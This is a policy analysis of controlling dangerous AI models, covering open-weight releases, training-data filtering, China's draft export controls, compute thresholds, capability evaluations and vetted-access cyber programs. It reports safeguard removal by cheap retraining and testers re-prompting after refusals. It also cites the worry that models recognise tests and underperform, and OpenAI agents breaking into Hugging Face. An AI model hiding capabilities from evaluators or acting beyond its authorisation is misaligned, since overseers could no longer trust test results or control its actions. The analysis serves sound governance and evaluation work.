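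Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips are a finite physical input that governments might use to control who builds the most advanced models. Their main objection is that no separate process turns peaceful AI into harmful AI. A reactor can run safely without bomb-grade uranium, but the same system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make nerve agents. They would rather have governments agree to limit their own uses of AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, and assess the risks of models before deployment. Agreements between states may restrain armies and intelligence services, but they do little about criminals who download a model.

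Vermeer accepts that the nuclear model might suit AI that could cause serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI doesn't depend on such assets, encryption software may be the appropriate comparison. The United States restricted its export until the late 1990s, but determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, and American companies lost sales. Deliberately weakened "export-grade" encryption also left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

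A frontier model is difficult to produce, like fissile material, but easy to copy, like encryption software. Controls on chips or large training runs can therefore slow the development of new capabilities, and good security can keep the weights from leaking. Once a developer publishes the weights, neither can do much to limit the model's spread.

### Open-weight models as the hard case

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, though sometimes they hardly need to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how testers gave hacking exercises to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and asked again when it occasionally refused.

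The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (working methods of attack) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. The model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, though this matters little once users have the weights.

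Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article answers that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Delangue is probably right about well-staffed technology companies, but other organizations are more at risk.

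Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure their marginal risk, meaning the danger they would add to that already posed by existing models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) retrained one of the models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The retrained model performed worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but not substantially more. This seems to be the right test for open weights, because it measures what the model can do after someone removes the safeguards.

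Bengio and colleagues warned, however, that small marginal risks can add up quickly. If a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, ten such releases in a row can raise that risk by 63%. The regulator would also need a fixed limit on total risk, and would have to enforce it even when a foreign developer had already passed it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

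Developers can also try to make models that never learn the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training. The models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects but about as well on everything else as models trained on unfiltered data.

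The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine, gets around part of the protection.

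Later results are mixed. Because filters miss some documents, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) presents a training method that steers a chosen kind of knowledge into particular parameters, which the developer can then delete. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) examines Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. The paper reports that retraining on viral sequences restored some of the missing ability.

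For biology, filtering comes closest to the nuclear practice of restricting a few sensitive steps, since it removes a narrow body of knowledge and leaves the rest. Filtering is less promising against cyberattacks. If a model's hacking skill comes from general programming skill, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview, there is no narrow set of documents to leave out. The experiments also used models far smaller than today's best, which may work out some of what they were never taught. A government could still make filtering a condition for publishing weights if it tested the result by retraining the model.

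### How far open models trail closed ones

A US bar on dangerous releases achieves less the sooner an equivalent model is available for download. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and most recent measurements put them four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

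CAISI likewise matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of a closed model from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2's release, and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. CAISI's fuller assessment adds that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

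These figures may make the open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. AISI also warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On the other hand, AISI did not try, as an attacker would, to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

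None of these studies measures the lag in biology. General ability is a rough guide to it at best, because only some developers filter biological data, and because a few months' difference in test scores may or may not cross the threshold at which a novice gets real help. So nobody can yet say with much confidence how long a bar on release would stay effective against biological weapons.

Price matters as well as capability, because an attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may not need the best model. A full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

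Even the time that defenders gain is hard to use. Firefox programmers publish their repairs before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a repair to find out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to deliver a repair to users almost as soon as they publish it, which a hospital with old equipment often can't do.

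### Distillation and China's draft controls

The length of the lag depends partly on how Chinese developers catch up. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale," according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but distillation is common in the industry and is not in itself illegal.

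Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up with US ones. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes a US official who says Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. All of them have an interest in the answer. If the US official is right, withholding a US model would also slow the Chinese developers who copy it. But if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research, they will develop similar capabilities at about the same time whatever the United States does.

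On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes the aim as protecting national security and preventing the outflow of core technology. Under the draft, companies could not export large models trained on the state's "core data" and would face restrictions on exporting those trained on "important data," according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

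Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls apply when a company transfers the technology or installs it on servers abroad. Offering a model only as a service resembles selling a country nuclear fuel but not an enrichment plant, since the company can cut off the customer.

But the draft largely gives up this advantage for open-weight models. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A social media account linked to state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly. Officials would probably struggle to restrict technology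 that finds software flaws while easing the export of general models that can also find them. The draft as written probably won't lengthen the lag much, but it would give the Chinese government a legal basis for stopping a release later.

### What a US bar would buy

Suppose an American company finishes a model with a dangerous cyber capability six months before an equally capable Chinese open-weight model would appear, and a US regulator delays the American release by three months. If the Chinese developer works independently, defenders have only three months to use the American model before attackers can download an equivalent. The delay can therefore leave defenders worse off, unless the regulator lets some of them use the model in the meantime. If the Chinese developer depends on distilling the American model, its release also slips by three months, and defenders still have six months.

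A bar that covers only the weights is more likely to be worthwhile. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would add one percentage point a year to the probability of a $500 billion catastrophe. Withholding them would then be worth about $2.5 billion if an equivalent model appeared six months later, and $10 billion if it took two years. Any repairs that defenders make in that time add to the benefit. The cost is fairly low because most customers can still use the model on the company's servers. Researchers and companies that need their own copy would lose the most, and some would turn to Chinese models.

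A US law could restrict only models that are more capable after retraining than the best available open-weight model. It could set a fixed limit for biology, where a single success could be catastrophic. The regulator would need to update the comparison model every few months, and a foreign release could suddenly make a restriction pointless.

Only agreement among the main developers' governments would lengthen the lag substantially. The nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, reached such an agreement during the Cold War because neither side wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China similarly share an interest in keeping the means of making biological weapons from terrorists. But while the nuclear suppliers could list enrichment plants and recognize one when they saw it, the two governments would first have to agree on tests to identify dangerous AI models.

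## Testing whether a model is dangerous

The US government does not yet have a settled test for dangerous AI models, let alone one that China would accept. Laws and company policies rely on two kinds of trigger, compute thresholds and capability evaluations. Compute thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the computation used to train a model rather than what it can do. Evaluations come closer to measuring danger, but their results are much less reliable.

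### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Anthropic's proposal for a US law uses the same figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

A developer can estimate the total before training begins. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about

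6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the European threshold. An inspector can check this against records of how many chips the developer used and for how long, without running the model at all.

But the same amount of computation produces more skill each year. If, for example, better methods halved the computation needed for a given skill every year, a skill that takes 10^25 operations today would take about an eighth of that in three years, and a model that has it would fall well below the threshold. The count also doesn't reflect what the model learned, so a model whose developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data can have the same count as one trained on unfiltered data.

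In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) call training compute a coarse measure that should set only a minimum level of control. They would give more weight to tests for dangerous capabilities when deciding who may use the most capable models.

### An attack on a simulated company

A best-practice guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, covers several kinds of evaluation. In an agentic evaluation, the model carries out a task by itself. A human uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without the model's help.

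The UK's AI Security Institute ran an agentic evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts. It later tested GLM-5.2 on the same network.

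Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Because the model made only ten attempts, its three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version succeeded six times out of ten. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance nearly one time in five. Its completion of the institute's other simulation, which no model had managed before, is better evidence of progress.

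An attacker only has to succeed once, and at a 30% success rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success and cost a few hundred dollars. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already entered. Many schools and hospitals probably have small, weakly defended networks.

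### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest uplift study in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

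The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts of the work. About 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

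The trial is weak evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while it was running, and developers had released more by the time the paper appeared, six months after the trial ended. A regulator that required a trial like this for every model would delay each one for most of its useful life.

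The result does not carry over to experts either. The models often suggested the wrong DNA fragments, a mistake that a trained biologist might catch but a novice could not. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

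The first draft of official guidance on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on November 24 and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. NIST is the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the government's new term for AI. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift trials and described standard libraries of tasks as one emerging solution to the problems these trials face. Such libraries should make trials quicker to set up and easier to compare.

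### How results mislead

Testers may fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, which makes it look safer than it is. Mythos Preview's scores in the simulated attacks were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect better results.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may do this more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. This matters most for loss of control, because a model that had learned to pursue its own aims would benefit from a low score.

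Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once the best models pass every test, the scores can't separate a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's attack simulations by May 2026. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that cyber skills were doubling every eight months. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February, then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten the faster trend. It now plans simulations with active defenders. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law in 2025 would probably have had to replace it within a year.

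Written tests can exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's o3 beat most specialists on a virology test, but when it was among the models available to novices in the laboratory trial, few of them completed the tasks. In a list of open measurement questions, NIST notes that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline and that some reports omit error bars. Without a baseline, a high score may only show that the questions were easy to answer with a search engine.

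A test result can also go out of date when the product changes. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, by about 85% so that it would stop refusing harmless questions, though it still barred work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). An approval based on the original filters would have needed to be reviewed again. The model itself can change too. Findings on Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, date from September 23 and concern an early version, while Anthropic released the model on November 9.

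A law would therefore have to require developers to test a model without its safeguards, to find out what it can do, and to test the safeguards whenever they substantially change them. The second test is of little use for an open-weight model, because other people can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

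### The judgment on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could help novices with known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, its report on pre-release tests, placed the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

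In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) examines the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours and the model's help to work on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, presumably as harmless substitutes for work on weapons. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the originality of its ideas.

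The 15 days are an estimate, not a time measured in a control group. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such estimates. Over its eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set it at models that can "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic had revised it by August, and the September wording about replacing experts sounds harder to reach. A model that cuts 15 days of work to two arguably gives significant help already. Anthropic can answer that faster work on an infeasible plan doesn't bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

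Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic never says what score would have put it at that level. Each new model does modestly better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is not enough to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of the resulting jump in capability.

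The doubt seems justified because Anthropic's case depends on those weaknesses persisting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed the model below CB-2 partly because it still had several of the failings that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. If one new training method fixed them all, the argument would no longer hold.

Anthropic admits in its April policy that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. This is reasonable for a technology that changes so fast, but it is a poor basis for a legal bar on release. A developer would want to know beforehand which results would bar its model, and a court would want to know whether the regulator had held a rival to the same standard.

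### What a positive result is worth

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous and that a test correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16%, are dangerous.

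Testing the flagged models a second time helps a great deal if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. The second test would clear all but about 10 of the harmless models and confirm about 16 of the dangerous ones, so 62% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. Requiring two flags would also let through about four dangerous models instead of two. If the regulator instead barred any model that either test flagged, it would miss almost no dangerous models, but about 90% of the models it barred would be harmless.

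Two tests with similar questions tend to misclassify the same models. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, at least 49 harmless models remain flagged, and only about a quarter of the flagged models are dangerous.

A compute threshold can help here, despite its faults. If it cuts the number of models to test from 1,000 to 100 and keeps all 20 dangerous ones, then with the first test alone, about 69% of the models flagged would be dangerous. But a dangerous model below the threshold would not be tested at all.

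A single test that flags a model as dangerous would therefore justify a closer look, and perhaps a short delay, more easily than a bar on release. Nobody knows how accurate these tests really are, because there is no collection of models known to be catastrophic to try them on.

### Who should run the tests

The developer has the best access to the model. It can test the model with safeguards removed for as long as it likes, and its staff know how to bring out the model's full capabilities. But it also profits from a release, and under a voluntary policy it judges its own test results.

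Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but they depend on the developer for access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days to run a few tests of the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR's assessment was only partly a second test in the sense of the example above, because any error in Anthropic's scores could have carried over into it.

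With much more internal information, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of the pace of development as a warning sign. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Mowshowitz disagreed. Who decides matters a good deal when a measurement is this close to the limit.

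A paid evaluator could hire more staff, but a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can pick a more lenient one next time. A regulator could instead assign the evaluator and collect the fee itself, and the bills before Congress also address how to choose evaluators. Researchers can guard against the influence of money too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial with novices and had a representative on its advisory board, but the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

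Government testers don't depend on fees, and they can use secret knowledge about weapons, as the National Security Agency does in its classified benchmarking. According to *The Mythos Boomerang*, five American developers had agreed by May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release. CAISI had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The public has seen few results for American models. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The assessments NIST has listed since then cover the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

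This secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats developers alike. By contrast, Britain's institute published its findings on Mythos Preview, including their limitations.

Government testers can be quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American centers apparently assessed the model within that period. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they found it well behind the frontier in cyber skills. But the assessment was preliminary and covered only one kind of danger. AEI, a think tank, argues that CAISI needs more staff, technical depth and authority before it can be a real evaluator.

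Toh and Jain would give the main role to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. A regulator could let the developer run the full set of tests and then repeat only a sample without warning, just as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 drew on the developer's own results as well as the government's tests. The regulator would need enough specialists to write new questions each time, because a developer can train its next model on the old ones.

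## Limited release to vetted users

If testing shows that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can still release the model to the public and reserve that capability for vetted users. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with hacking skills in 2026, and their programs are the best evidence so far of how a partial bar works.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that developers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five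 million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public. It expected other developers, perhaps less cautious ones, to have similar models before long, and it wanted software firms to fix what they could first. It also had no safeguards that reliably blocked the most dangerous answers. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, which were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the open-source nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered to cover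 up to $100 million of usage. The programmer Simon Willison, who is not part of the program, agreed with the decision the same day (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

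Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws of all severities but knew of only 97 repairs, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The count was early, since developers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may not have known of every repair. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. A shortage of people with time to repair the code seems to have limited repairs more than a lack of access to the best model did.

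Most defenders were left out at first, and hospitals, water utilities and power companies were poorly represented until June 2, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Potential harm is a sensible basis for choosing the first 200 members, but Anthropic also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools.

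### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users. *Behold Mythos!* explains that they are the same model, except that Fable 5 does not answer prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation. Separate programs called classifiers check the requests. If one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

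A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards. This may be partly because Anthropic had settled for a cruder filter, since blocking a whole subject is easier than telling a defender's question from an attacker's. Penn said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the filter was deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work. Customers still had to take the company's word that the safeguards had become good enough. Three days later, the US government forced both models offline.

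### How a company vets its users

Since October 6, Anthropic has run its vetting through three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Studying malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
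| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants first prove their identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work. For Red Team Access they must also prove that they do this work, for example with a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. This matters because hired testers use the same techniques as criminal hackers, and the owner's permission distinguishes them.

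Approval loosens the filters only as far as the user's tier allows. Nobody may use the model for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for the top tier. Anthropic normally keeps records of approved users' activity to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It also requires measures against account theft, because a thief could do everything the vetted owner was allowed to do. If Anthropic sees a violation of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

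OpenAI planned a wider initial release. In April it intended to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber program once they had verified their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it created two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security research.

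In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. The public version of Sol responded to 1.5%, and the Blue version to 2%, even though OpenAI had removed Blue's outer filters. Most of Blue's remaining refusals presumably come from the model's own training to refuse. A defender in the lower tier may therefore pass the identity check and still be unable to do the work. OpenAI released its next model, Astra, broadly but initially limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

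Anthropic has a similar arrangement for biology. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, approved researchers could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, and the company vets life scientists for Mythos 5.1 through a program run with the US government. As of September, only US organizations could get Mythos 5.1, according to the guide. A researcher's purpose is harder to check in biology than in computer security, because a virus has no owner who can authorize an experiment on it. A reviewer would have to rely on the scientist's institution, its funding and its biosafety approvals, which would do little to reveal a trusted employee's bad intentions.

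### What the restrictions cost

Legitimate users often run into the filters. If 5% of sessions trigger them and one session in a thousand is malicious, 98% of the interrupted sessions are harmless, even with every malicious one caught. Fable 5 users still get an answer from the weaker model, so they often lose little. They lose more when they are trying to confirm a difficult flaw, because that is where the stronger model has an advantage. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters may block permitted work even for approved users.

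Small firms have more trouble getting approved. A testing firm without a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw must show, among other things, that it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. A new company may fail to qualify no matter how skilled its founders are. Firms also need separate approval for each service they want to sell, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers ask the model their own questions.

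Foreign applicants face a further hurdle. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital or software firm cannot change its country's laws.

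Open-source maintainers can now apply as individuals, and in August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source work, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits help maintainers write and test repairs, but don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking those repairs.

The misuse that vetting prevents is much harder to measure. An attacker who fails the identity check may give up, switch to an open-weight model or steal somebody's account, and the company usually can't tell which. There seem to be no public figures on attacks prevented, so the main evidence of benefit is the number of flaws repaired. Vetting also can't stop harm that no customer requests. In August, OpenAI was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

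### Large firms first

Critics of selective access object that it lets Anthropic and OpenAI decide which cybersecurity companies succeed. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among its launch partners, and OpenAI later let the same three build its cyber models into their products. Smaller rivals have to use a weaker tool until they are approved. The AI companies also profit, since they can charge for a capability they describe as too dangerous to sell to everyone. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

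The reply is that defenders need a head start and that large firms can do the most with one. When Microsoft or Apple patches its operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including customers of the excluded firms. A wider program would also have given thieves more accounts to steal when Anthropic lacked adequate filters.

This is a better justification for the first few months than for a lasting arrangement. By the fall, an independent researcher could expect an answer on Defense Access in two days, which removes much of the objection at the lowest tier. The objection remains for offensive testing, where small firms wait longest. A law that relied on vetted access could require developers to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and allow appeals to somebody outside the company. Developers could still move quickly, and a security firm would not depend on the goodwill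 of a supplier that may also be its competitor.

### When a head start helps

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In late August it joined OpenAI and more than 100 other companies in warning that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Whether that is long enough depends on the defense. For a single software flaw, a head start works if

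time to find + time to repair + time to install < time until attackers have the capability.

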